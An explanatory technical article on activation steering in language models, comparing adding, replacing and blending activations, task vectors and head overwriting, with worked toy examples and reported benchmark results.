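# Blending original and edited activations in activation steering

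## What does it mean to blend an original and an edited activation?

Activation steering techniques change what a language model does by editing its activations, the vectors of numbers that the model computes as it processes text. They leave the model's weights, the numbers set during training, unchanged, so the same model can run with an edit on one request and without it on the next.

Blending takes a weighted average of the original activation and a new vector, which preserves part of what the model had computed. It falls between the simplest edit, which adds a vector to the activation, and a more drastic one, which replaces the activation with another vector. How much this preservation matters depends on what the original activation contains, which in turn depends on how the transformer works, the network design behind nearly all current language models.

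### One token in one layer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. In GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, the stream at each token position is a vector of 1,600 numbers.

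Each layer begins with attention, the step that moves information between token positions. Take the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" and follow the last arrow, the position from which the model predicts the next word. Several attention heads work there side by side. Each head multiplies the stream at the last arrow by a weight matrix to get a query. It multiplies the stream at every position so far by two other matrices, which gives each position a key and a value. The dot product of the query with a key is that position's score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head averages the values with those weights. The average is the head output:

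head output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, and d is the length of a key. If a head puts weight 0.6 on "Green", 0.3 on "Red" and spreads the other 0.1 over the rest of the prompt, its output at the last arrow consists mostly of the values of the two colour words.

A head output is short, often 64 or 128 numbers, so the layer uses a matrix called the output projection to map it to the width of the stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that this matrix splits into one block per head. Multiplying each head output by its own block and adding the products to the stream gives exactly the same answer as the standard description, which joins all the head outputs end to end and multiplies the result by the whole matrix. An experimenter can therefore edit one head output without changing the other heads' contributions in that layer.

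After attention, a second component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms each position separately and adds its result to the stream. Then the next layer starts.

### The origin of activation addition

Researchers did arithmetic on the internal vectors of image generators before they steered language models, and found directions that put a smile on a face. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues found vectors that steered a language model's completions, but they had to run a new optimisation for every vector. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) removed the need for this optimisation in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. Their method, activation addition, runs the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and records the residual stream at the same layer for each. The difference between the recordings is the steering vector v. While the model processes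 a user's prompt, the method adds v, multiplied by a strength s, to the stream at that layer, and the remaining layers run as usual. Given "I hate you because", the unedited model continued with an insult, while the model with the love vector added continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

In a more systematic test, the team subtracted the activations for a blank prompt from those for "weddings" and tried the resulting vector at every layer of GPT-2-XL. At the best layer, more than 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, against about 2% without the edit. The sample was 200 completions of a single prompt, according to the first version of the paper, *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues). The result therefore shows that the effect can be very large, but it is weaker evidence of how reliably the effect carries over to other prompts.

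Two variants soon followed. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) independently developed a method that adds vectors to the outputs of selected heads to make answers more truthful. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged the difference in activations over many pairs of examples instead of using just one. Addition has stayed the default. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 130 papers in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* and found that it was the most popular way of editing activations. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) still treats addition as the basic setting but also lists newer rules that rescale or rotate activations.

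### Adding, replacing and blending

Here o is the activation that the model computed, t is a vector to bring in, and the mixing weight α is a number from 0 to 1. The last column of the table shows the result of applying each edit to the toy activation o = (3, 1), with t = (1, 4) and α = 0.25. For the addition, t is the steering vector and 0.25 is its strength.

| Edit | New activation | Share of o that remains | Result |
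|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | o + sv | all of it | (3.25, 2) |
| Full replacement | t | none | (1, 4) |
| Blending | (1−α)o + αt | 1−α | (2.5, 1.75) |

Setting α = 0 keeps the original activation, and setting α = 1 fully replaces it with the edited one. The strength s has no such upper limit, and researchers usually have to find a workable value by trial and error.

Blending and adding look alike on the page, and rearranging the blend shows how they are related:

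(1−α)o + αt = o + α(t − o)

So a blend is also an addition, but the vector it adds, α(t − o), depends on the original activation. In the example, t − o is (−2, 3), so a blend with α = 0.25 adds (−0.5, 0.75), while adding 0.25t moves the activation by (0.25, 1). The two edits move the first number in opposite directions. It is 3 in o and 1 in t, so the blend lowers it to 2.5, while the addition raises it to 3.25, further from t.

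Suppose another prompt produces o = (1, 3). The blend now moves the activation by 0.25 × (0, 1) = (0, 0.25), much less than before, because this activation was closer to t. The addition still moves it by (0.25, 1), as it would for any input. The two prompts' activations differed by (2, −2) before the edit, and addition leaves that difference unchanged. Blending reduces it to (1.5, −1.5). Full replacement reduces it to zero, so the activations at that point in the model no longer distinguish the two prompts.

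On average, though, a blend does act like a steering vector. Let m be the mean of the original activations over many inputs. The push then splits into two parts:

α(t − o) = α(t − m) + α(m − o)

The first part is the same for every input. It is a steering vector t − m at strength α, and if t is itself an average of activations, t − m is a difference of averages of the kind that Rimsky and colleagues add. For the two toy inputs, m is (2, 2), so this part is (−0.25, 0.5), halfway between the pushes that the blend gave them. The second part pulls each activation towards the mean and averages to zero over the inputs. Blending differs from a well-chosen addition only in this second part, which shrinks the differences between inputs.

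All of this assumes that t is fixed. If t depends on o, the line between the two edits moves. *HyperTransport* (2026), which deals with image generators, uses a form that covers both cases. In the notation used here it is

(1−α)o + α(w ⊙ o + b)

where w and b are fixed vectors and ⊙ means multiplying number by number. When every entry of w is 1, the expression collapses to o + αb, an ordinary steering vector, and *HyperTransport* notes that the methods of Li and colleagues and of Rimsky and colleagues are both of this kind. When every entry of w is 0, the target is the fixed vector b and the result is a blend in the plain sense. A formula with (1−α) in front of o is therefore no guarantee that the edit removes any of o, since the target may put it back.

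Steering methods are now classified partly by whether the edit depends on the input, which has become one of the main distinctions between them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) puts activation addition, which adds a fixed vector at a fixed strength, in the lowest class and ranks edits that scale with the current activation above it. Wehner and colleagues call input-independent steering suboptimal because some inputs may need a different direction or strength. A blend with a fixed t addresses only a small part of this problem. It changes the activation more when the activation is farther from t, but it includes no check for whether a given prompt needs steering.

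### Recording a task from examples

Much of the work on replacing and blending gets its t from in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from worked examples in the prompt. The prompt about apples and limes comes from *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023). A model can answer "Yellow" when the prompt includes the two examples (a few-shot prompt), but when it sees only "Corn →" (a zero-shot prompt), nothing indicates that the answer should be a colour.

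The weights are the same in both cases, so the difference must lie in the activations. Hendel and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the last arrow of a few-shot prompt, then used the recording to replace the stream at the arrow of a zero-shot prompt, at the same layer. The recorded prompt ended in a dummy word, "Plum", so that the vector could not simply contain the answer for "Corn".

A single recording still carries traces of the particular examples and the dummy word. Averaging over many prompts thins these out, and the average is a task embedding. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Head Selection for Injecting ICL-Derived Task Embeddings*, build 50 prompts for a task, each with ten examples drawn at random from its training set. They run the model on every prompt and record the output of every attention head at the last token. For each head they then compute

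t = (t₁ + t₂ + … + t₅₀) / 50

where t₁ is the head's output on the first prompt, and so on. The result is one task embedding per head, which they blend into that head's output when the model later runs on a prompt without examples.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, give good evidence that such averages carry the task. They averaged head outputs in the same way, after the output projection. To test each head, they ran prompts with scrambled examples and replaced the head's output with its average. They then summed the averages of the most influential heads and added the sum to the residual stream of a zero-shot prompt. Across six tasks, such as giving antonyms and naming capitals, this raised accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 (70 billion). These figures count only the questions that the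 model answers correctly when given ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers. The choice of heads mattered a great deal, since adding an average of the whole residual stream instead brought GPT-J to only 9.5%.

The steering vector in activation addition is a difference between two activations, such as "Love" minus "Hate", so it gives a direction to move in. A task embedding is instead an average of whole activations, roughly what the model would have computed at that point had the examples been present. This makes it a natural target to move towards, although Todd and colleagues' experiment shows that adding it can also work.

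### Where and when to edit

*Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (Stoehr, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes the location of an edit by its layer, token position and site within the layer. With one site per layer, a 19-token prompt in GPT-2-XL has 19 × 48 = 912 possible locations. Editing individual attention heads multiplies the count by the number of heads per layer. GPT-J, for example, has 16 heads in each of its 28 layers.

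According to *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026), most methods edit the residual stream, and recent work also edits attention heads and MLPs. The effect of a given α depends heavily on the site. Blending one head's output with α = 0.25 removes a quarter of what that head contributes at that position. The same blend on the residual stream removes a quarter of everything there, including the token's starting vector and the results of every earlier layer. Li and colleagues chose to edit head outputs for a related reason, which was to leave out the heads that had little to do with truthfulness. *Activation adding experiments with llama-7b*, an informal write-up from 2023, reports more intelligible text from adding to a layer's attention output than to the whole layer's output, though this result rests on reading sample completions.

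The methods also differ in which tokens they edit. Activation addition edits positions in the prompt. Rimsky and colleagues add their vector at every position after the user's prompt, and Li and colleagues repeat their edit for each new token of the answer. Wehner and colleagues note that steering at every token can be more effective but does more harm to the model's other capabilities.

Park and colleagues edit once, at the last token of the prompt. The blended head output changes the stream at that token, which changes the keys and values that later layers compute there. The model stores these keys and values, and every token that follows can attend to them, so one edit can shape a whole answer. Some earlier methods inject task embeddings at several positions. Park and colleagues avoid this partly for simplicity and partly to keep from pushing the generated text further than they intend.

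## What does replacing an attention output outright destroy, and when does it work anyway?

Replacing an attention output outright can deprive later layers of information about the prompt and give them a combination of values that never occurs when the model runs normally. Several methods still gain accuracy by replacing head outputs, or the whole residual stream at one position. This works because a transformer holds information about the prompt in many places.

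### The part specific to the query

Take one head at the last token of a prompt, and let the prompts differ only in the query, the item that the model has to respond to, such as "Corn". The head output o varies from query to query. With m again as the mean, call whatever is left for a particular query r:

o = m + r

The mean is the same for every query, so everything that this output reveals about the query is in r. Putting m + r into the formula for a blend gives

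(1−α)o + αt = [(1−α)m + αt] + (1−α)r

The part in square brackets does not depend on the query. The query-specific part is multiplied by 1−α, so its variance is multiplied by (1−α)². A quarter of that variance remains at α = 0.5, and only 1% remains at α = 0.9. At α = 1, the output is t for every query.

Suppose two queries produce the outputs (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their mean is (3, 0), the parts specific to each query are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the outputs lie 2 apart. Let the replacement t be (7, 0). With α = 0.75, the blends are (6, 0.25) and (6, −0.25), which lie 0.5 apart, and the variance of the second coordinate drops from 1 to 1/16. With α = 1, both outputs become (7, 0).

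Strictly speaking, the blend with α = 0.75 has lost no information. Anyone who knows α and t can undo it:

o = (blend − αt) / (1−α)

For the first query this gives (6 − 5.25, 0.25) / 0.25 = (3, 1), the original output. The same calculation recovers the original output for any α below 1, so blending erases the difference between two queries' outputs only when α = 1.

The signal shrinks relative to everything else in the model, because the head's output joins the residual stream alongside the outputs of other heads, which keep their full size. If the rest of the stream varies along the same direction with a variance of 1, for reasons unrelated to this query, the signal-to-noise ratio falls from 1 to 1/16.

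The later layers also have fixed weights, which training fitted to the signal at its usual size. For example, a unit in the next MLP might output max(0, y − 0.5), where y is the second number in the example. Before the edit, it outputs 0.5 for the first query and 0 for the second. After the blend, it outputs 0 for both, because 0.25 and −0.25 are both below 0.5. The difference between the queries is still in the stream, but it no longer affects this unit's output.

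The damage from replacing a head's output therefore depends on the head's r. A head whose output hardly changes from query to query loses little. Removing r could even help if a prompt without examples leads the head to pass on something irrelevant. The derivation assumes a fixed t. An edit that instead replaces o with a transformed copy of itself, such as a rotated one, can keep the query-specific part even at α = 1.

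### Values outside normal operation

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) named the two harms deletion and spoofing, and gave a way to tell them apart. The paper studies ablation, which means disabling one part of a model, usually by replacing its output, to see how much that part matters. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is the damage done by the inserted value itself. That value may lead the model to process the input as if it were a different one, or it may conflict with what the rest of the model has computed, producing later activations unlike any that arose in training.

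Replacing an output with any constant deletes all of its information, so if one constant does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from spoofing. Li and Janson therefore used gradient descent to find the constant that changes the model's predictions least. They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the model has to name the right person. For the median component, counting attention heads and MLP blocks, the best constant did 33% as much damage as the component's own mean and 11% as much as zero. So for a typical component, at least two thirds of the harm from inserting the mean was spoofing. These figures come from one small model on one task, and the proportions may be quite different elsewhere, but they suggest that the choice of t matters a great deal at α = 1 and that losing information can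 do less harm than spoofing.

A task embedding is meant to make the model process a prompt without examples as if examples had come first. The problem is that the embedding averages over other queries, while the activations around it still reflect a prompt with no examples.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that combining values from different natural activations can produce an activation that would not occur naturally. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that enough swaps of this kind will leave the natural region unless it is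 a box aligned with the axes. Overwriting selected heads is the same kind of swap on a larger scale, because the outputs of a layer's heads are joined end to end into one long vector and the edit changes only some blocks of it.

They also measured three common kinds of edit in real networks, including adding a difference of averages. In each case the edited activations were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. They point out that such edits can still be valid, because later computation may not depend on the direction in which an activation has shifted. An edit is dangerous when it switches on a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural activations.

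Their example network has three units and takes an activation h of four numbers. It classifies h as class A if the units' outputs sum to more than zero.

- Unit 1 outputs max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5).
- Unit 2 outputs max(0, h₂ − 0.5).
- Unit 3 outputs max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

Class A and class B each have two natural activations, and the table includes only one of class B's. The last row shows full replacement on the same network.

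| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first case: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second case: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B plus the difference between the class averages: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B replaced by the class A average: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

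The addition produces the answer "class A", but only through unit 3, which no natural activation switches on. Replacement does not switch on unit 3, but it fails for a different reason. One class A activation switches on unit 1 and the other switches on unit 2, but their average is too weak to switch on either, so the network does not classify it as class A. Blending the class B activation with that average does not help, because it only moves the activation part of the way to a point that already fails, and every unit stays at zero.

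An unnatural activation can also have an effect that appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a context signal. Normally the signal has to exceed 1 to change the answer to a third class, but after the addition 0.75 is enough. An edit can therefore look safe on every prompt in a test set and still change the answer on others.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, looked for this problem in language models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Nobody knows which edits to a real model work for the wrong reason, so they planted hidden pathways, made of extra units or extra inputs to existing ones, that stay inactive on every test prompt. They then switched the pathways off to see which successful edits had relied on them. They ran about 1.4 million edits.

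Distance from the natural activations was a poor warning sign that an edit had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen scored it by how often a success through a planted pathway lay further from the natural activations than a genuine success did, so 0.5 is chance. On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the planted-pathway successes were, if anything, closer. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, flags a replaced activation when its Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the natural spread in each direction, exceeds 2. In Liu and Chen's tests, that distance scored between 0.28 and 0.82 depending on the model, the task and the kind of pathway, so neither a flag nor its absence reliably shows whether a success is genuine.

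The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. Liu and Chen held the later MLP neurons within their normal ranges and measured how much of the model's preference for its answer disappeared. No successful full replacement, in any model or task, lost more than the size of a typical preference. But on the planted pathways, the test caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes when single neurons left their ranges, and at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was abnormal. Overwriting some heads and leaving others would probably produce such combinations. Liu and Chen's replacements inserted a recording from a single real prompt into the residual stream at one position, so their result is good evidence for edits of that kind and much weaker evidence for inserting averages into dozens of heads.

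### How the query survives

When Hendel and colleagues replace the residual stream at the arrow in "Corn →", they discard everything the model has computed at that position up to the chosen layer. The inserted recording, which they call a task vector, supplies the task. They leave the separate stream at "Corn" unchanged, so the attention heads at the arrow can still retrieve the query from it in each later layer.

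The overwrite works only if enough layers remain after it. If it came after the last layer, every query would get the same answer, because the model would only convert the vector into word probabilities. A vector recorded at a very early layer is less useful because the model has had little chance to work out the task from the examples. Hendel and colleagues tried different layers and found that accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate depth in LLaMA models of 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters.

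At the best layer, replacement kept around 80–90% of the accuracy that the models reached with examples in the prompt. Without examples or an edit, they reached only 10–20%. These are averages over 18 tasks, including translation, antonyms and capital cities, in seven models. Impurities in a single recording also contribute to the remaining gap, so the gap doesn't measure only the loss of query information.

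In another experiment, the team gave the model a prompt with examples of one task and inserted the vector for a different task. The model's answers mostly matched the inserted vector's task, even though the later layers could still attend to the examples. When the examples turned present-tense verbs into the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, 95% of the answers were correct for the "-ing" task. For two other pairs of tasks, the figures were 77% and 78%. All of these tasks are simple and have single-token answers, so the experiments do not test whether one vector is enough for longer or more complex answers.

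*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) includes this division of labour in its definition of a task vector, which must come from a prompt without the test query. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes how the model forms and uses such a vector as poorly understood, and conjectures that the vector is a linear combination of the examples.

Overwriting selected heads is a milder edit than overwriting the residual stream, because the stream at the last token keeps the results of all earlier layers, the MLPs and every head outside the selection. How much the model loses depends on which heads the edit replaces. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) replaced the outputs of 1% to 20% of the heads in 12 models with each head's average output over a mixture of tasks, using prompts that contained ten examples.

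Overwriting did the most damage when applied to the heads that rank highest on Todd and colleagues' test for heads that carry a task. It did far less when applied to induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Many researchers had considered these heads the main mechanism of in-context learning. Some heads score highly on both measures, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the experiment without overwriting the top 2% of task-carrying heads. In models above 1 billion parameters, overwriting induction heads then did about as little harm as overwriting random heads.

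An average over many tasks does not specify any one of them, so the models most likely lost more information about the task than about the query. This is encouraging for methods that insert task embeddings, because they put task information back into heads of this kind.

Tests on small groups of heads can still understate the damage from replacing large ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) found that the effect of ablating several heads is not the sum of their separate effects. A later MLP may work reasonably well with either of two heads, so each looks dispensable until an edit removes both. The damage also depends on the prompt. In experiments in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025), ablating induction heads usually did more damage than ablating another group, but the order reversed when none of the examples had the same label as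 the query. Heads that are safe to replace on one kind of prompt may therefore be a bad choice on another.

### Overwriting selected heads

The best-known method that overwrites attention head outputs came from work on models that process both images and text. In Qwen-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, one image takes up 256 of the maximum 8,192 tokens, so a prompt has room for few examples. *Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning* (Huang, Mitra and colleagues, 2024) moves the examples out of the prompt and into the activations in three steps.

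1. Average the head outputs over 100 prompts with four examples each, which gives one task embedding per head from 400 examples.
2. Choose the heads to overwrite, using another 100 examples in the format of the final task. Each head has a probability of selection. In each round the method draws 32 random sets of heads, overwrites each set with the averages, and measures how well the model predicts the first token of the correct answer. An algorithm called REINFORCE then raises the probability of choices that did well.
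3. On a new question, replace the outputs of the chosen heads with their averages.

The mixing weight α is either 0 or 1 for every head. SITE, Park and colleagues' method, allows values in between.

*Where and What Matters* (Ma, Gou and colleagues, 2025) kept the full replacement but changed how the heads and their replacement values are chosen. Its method, Sensitivity-aware Task Vectors, runs the model on the same questions with and without examples and measures how far each head's output moves. It selects the heads whose outputs move most, 64 by default. For each head, it sorts the recorded outputs into 16 clusters and uses each cluster's centre as a candidate value. REINFORCE then picks one candidate per head, which is used for every question. The search for heads took 88 seconds, compared with 6,000 for Multimodal Task Vectors.

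The table shows percentage accuracy on two sets of questions about images. VizWiz contains photographs taken by blind people and their questions about them, while OK-VQA's questions require knowledge from outside the image. The last row comes from Ma and colleagues and the others from Huang and colleagues. Idefics2 has 8 billion parameters.

| Method | VizWiz, Qwen-VL | OK-VQA, Qwen-VL | VizWiz, Idefics2 | OK-VQA, Idefics2 |
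|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 35.2 | 58.6 | 31.3 | 52.4 |
| 4 examples in the prompt | 42.0 | 62.0 | 40.8 | 51.5 |
| 8 examples in the prompt | 44.3 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 52.3 |
| Multimodal Task Vectors | 45.6 | 62.0 | 52.5 | 53.0 |
| Sensitivity-aware Task Vectors | 58.3 | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.1 |

Replacement helped a great deal on VizWiz but very little on OK-VQA, where on Qwen-VL it only did as well as putting four examples in the prompt. Differences of a point or two on OK-VQA may mean nothing, since Ma and colleagues measured 60.5% for Multimodal Task Vectors on Qwen-VL, while Huang and colleagues had reported 62.0%. Replacement likely helped more on VizWiz because many of its questions need a particular kind of answer, either a few words or "unanswerable" when the picture does not contain the answer, and a fixed vector can convey that. OK-VQA depends more on knowledge about the particular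 image, which an average over other images cannot supply.

The comparison with prompting also depends on how many examples each method gets. With 25 examples in the prompt, Qwen-VL scored 49.8% on VizWiz and beat the standard version of Multimodal Task Vectors. When Huang and colleagues also put 25 examples in each of the 100 prompts they averaged over, their method's score rose to 56.4%.

Their tests on pictures of flowers and birds provide evidence that the query survives. The prompt showed one labelled picture from each of two species, and the model had to say which species a third picture belonged to. None of these species had appeared in the data used to compute the averages, so the answer had to come from the prompt. Overwriting the chosen heads raised Qwen-VL's accuracy from 55.0% to 78.1% on flowers and from 56.5% to 80.0% on birds. Three other models, which already scored above 80%,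 gained between about 1 and 6 points. Enough information about the three pictures therefore reached the answer by routes other than the overwritten heads.

The exact value of t seems to matter less than one might think. On another model, ViLA-1.5-8B, Huang and colleagues took the values from a single prompt with four examples. Accuracy on VizWiz was 57.4%, slightly above the 55.2% from averages over 100 prompts. Much of this accuracy may have come from the choice of heads, which used its own examples. Ngong, Reza and Near (2026), in *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning*, added random noise to the averages so that an attacker could not tell whose data had gone into them. VizWiz accuracy was still about 50%, compared with 55% without the noise and 35% without examples. This suggests that small departures from natural values are not generally ruinous.

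Ma and colleagues provide the clearest sign that overwriting has a limit. When they varied the number of overwritten heads in Qwen-VL on VizWiz, accuracy rose from 35.2% with no edit to 49.2%, then fell sharply beyond about 300 heads. The split of o into m and r suggests why. The method ranks heads by how much the examples change them, so each extra head adds less information about the task than the one before, but overwriting it still removes its whole query-specific part, r. Past some point the losses outweigh the gains. The experiment cannot separate the effects of deletion and spoofing, because both grow with the number of heads. The ranking also doesn't account for r, so it may pick a head that responds strongly to examples and is just as important for the query.

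The team gained a further 9.1 points from the choice of values by raising the number of clusters, and the gain levelled off at around 32 clusters. This fits the toy network above, where the average of two working activations did not work. A cluster centre averages only recordings that resemble each other, so it is less likely to fall in the gap between two different patterns. But the chosen centre is as fixed as a plain average, so it restores no information about the current query. The team ran the cluster test with 300 heads, close to the point where accuracy starts to fall, rather than the default 64, so the benefit may be larger or smaller at other settings.

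### Function vectors are additions

Todd and colleagues also build their function vectors from averaged head outputs, but they add the sum of these averages to the residual stream, so every head keeps its own output and r stays at full size. They add it about a third of the way through the model. The number of heads in the sum grows with the model's size, from 10 in GPT-J to 100 in the largest Llama 2.

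The vector works on prompts unlike the ones it came from. Todd and colleagues added a vector for antonyms while GPT-J continued ordinary sentences, such as one that began by asking what a word means. The correct antonym appeared within five tokens in 46% to 68% of cases, depending on the sentence, compared with less than 3% without the vector. When the team shuffled the answers in prompts with ten examples, function vectors for six tasks raised accuracy from 39.1% to 90.8% in GPT-J and from 52.3% to 96.5% in the largest Llama 2. These accuracies, like the zero-shot results, count only questions that the model gets right with proper examples.

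Keeping the original is not always an advantage, though. Adding an average of the whole residual stream barely helped GPT-J in Todd and colleagues' zero-shot test, whereas Hendel and colleagues, whose seven models include GPT-J, kept most of the few-shot accuracy by replacing the stream with a similar recording. To see how the edits differ, write the recording as t = m + d, where d is the change that the examples bring about:

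- Replacing o with t gives m + d.
- Adding t to o gives 2m + r + d.
- Adding only d to o gives m + r + d.

Adding a whole activation doubles the part that all prompts share, which may push the residual stream far from its usual values. A function vector causes less of this problem because it duplicates the shared part of only a few heads. This doubling can be only part of the explanation, because adding a whole activation also raised GPT-J from 39.1% to 79.5% on the prompts with shuffled examples. The two teams also used different tasks, and Hendel and colleagues picked the best layer for each model, while Todd and colleagues used a fixed one.

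Ma and colleagues ran both of these older methods on image tasks, and both did badly. With Idefics2, accuracy on the flower task fell from 82.8% without an edit to 51.0% with Hendel and colleagues' replacement and 54.4% with function vectors. Adding a function vector deletes nothing, yet it still brought accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing between two species. Ma and colleagues used both methods as baselines for a rival method they were proposing, and such results depend on the implementation. For function vectors on VizWiz with Qwen-VL, they report 40.5%, while Huang and colleagues report 36.4%.

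On some tasks, steering fails because of the vector itself. Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, used a small transformer that learns numerical functions from examples, such as y = w · x with a different w in each prompt. They tested it on prompts longer than any in its training, where it can no longer work out the function by itself. Adding a function vector, the plain sum of a few heads' average outputs, did not restore the ability, even though adding overwrites nothing. Their own method, which gives each head's average a learned weight and adds a separate sum at every layer, worked on these tasks. The averages therefore contained the function, but the plain sum did not make it usable.

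## What blend does attention itself make when examples are added to the prompt?

When examples are added to a prompt, an attention head's output becomes a weighted average of the output it would compute from the original tokens alone and the output it would compute from the examples alone. The weight on the examples' output is the examples' share of the head's attention. This is exact only for a single head whose inputs stay fixed, but it explains why blending activations is a natural way to imitate a prompt.

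### Splitting the average in two

Take "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" again, and follow one head at the last arrow. The original tokens are "Corn →" and everything before them is examples. Softmax raises e to the power of each token's score, then divides by the total over all tokens. Let Z_Q be the sum of these exponentiated scores over the original tokens, and let S_Q be the sum of each token's exponentiated score times its value. Z_D and S_D are the same sums over the examples. Then

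head output = (S_Q + S_D) / (Z_Q + Z_D)

If the head could see only one group, its output would be o_Q = S_Q / Z_Q or o_D = S_D / Z_D. Substituting S_Q = Z_Q o_Q and S_D = Z_D o_D gives

head output = (1−α)o_Q + αo_D, with α = Z_D / (Z_Q + Z_D)

Here is a small case, which ignores the tokens with negligible scores:

| Token | Exponentiated score | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Corn | 6 | (4, 0) |
| → (the last arrow) | 3 | (1, 3) |
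| Red | 2 | (0, 5) |
| Green | 1 | (3, 2) |

The original tokens have Z_Q = 9 and o_Q = (3, 1). The examples have Z_D = 3 and o_D = (1, 4). So α is 3/(9 + 3) = 0.25 and the head output is 0.75 × (3, 1) + 0.25 × (1, 4) = (2.5, 1.75). Averaging all four values directly gives the same answer.

*Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2021) derives this identity for prefix tuning, a training method that puts learned keys and values in front of the real ones in every layer. *Mimic In-Context Learning for Multimodal Tasks* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) derives it for worked examples.

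### What the weight depends on

Exponentiated scores are always positive, so α lies strictly between 0 and 1. A head can come close to full replacement, but α = 0.9 already requires Z_D to be nine times Z_Q.

The scores depend on the query, so α changes with every token and differs between heads. If the next token's query raised each example's score by 1, Z_D would grow from 3 to about 8.2 and α from 0.25 to 0.48. Adding a second copy of the examples with the same scores would double Z_D and raise α from 0.25 to 0.4 without changing o_D. A constant α is therefore an approximation even for a single head.

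Holding t constant is a further approximation, because the head computes o_D with the current query and can put more weight on the examples that resemble the current question. Prompting and blending both scale the original output by 1−α, but o_D, unlike a fixed vector, can add information that suits the query.

The identity also doesn't give the right weight for a task embedding, because a task embedding comes from whole head outputs, which are already blends rather than o_D alone. Suppose the natural α is 0.25 on every prompt. Blending in the task embedding with a weight of 0.25 gives the examples only 0.25 × 0.25 = 1/16 of the result. A weight of 1 gives them their natural share of 1/4 but removes everything specific to the current query. No single weight gives both the examples and the current query their natural shares, so the best compromise has to be found by search or training.

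Within a layer, added text does not change how a head divides its attention among the original tokens. In the example, "Corn" and the arrow have weights of 2/3 and 1/3 before the examples are added and 1/2 and 1/4 afterwards, so "Corn" still has twice the weight of the arrow. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) states this as a theorem for a fixed query: the original weights all shrink by the same factor, and the output stays on the straight line between o_Q and o_D.

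### What the identity leaves out

In the first layer, the original tokens start from nearly the same vectors whether or not examples come before them. By the second layer, attention has added information from the examples to the stream at "Corn", so the key and value there have changed. The query at the arrow has changed too.

Woo, Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples*, separate this effect from the blend. Let o be the head output without examples, and let o_Q now be the average over the original tokens after the examples have altered them. The total change in the head output is

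α(o_D − o) + (1−α)(o_Q − o)

A blend can imitate the first term. The second term, which Woo and colleagues call the context change, depends on everything the examples changed in earlier layers, so no choice of α in this head can supply it. An edit to one layer therefore imitates only part of a prompt's effect, even if its α and t are perfect.

### How much a constant loses

Jiang and colleagues tested a constant weight. Their method, MimIC, adds a learned vector v, multiplied by an estimate of α, to each head's output. To estimate α, it calculates Z_Q from the real scores and predicts the logarithm of Z_D from the query with a small linear function. They trained the vectors and functions on 1,000 samples per dataset so that the model, running without examples, would match its own activations with 32 examples and also give the right answers.

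On Idefics-9b, a model that handles images and text, this raised accuracy on the VQAv2 set of image questions from 29.3% to 59.6%. With one constant learned weight per head, the same for every query, accuracy was 58.0%. On OK-VQA, accuracy was 30.5% without an edit, 50.9% with constant weights and 52.1% with weights that varied by query. Constant weights kept about 95% of the gain on both question sets.

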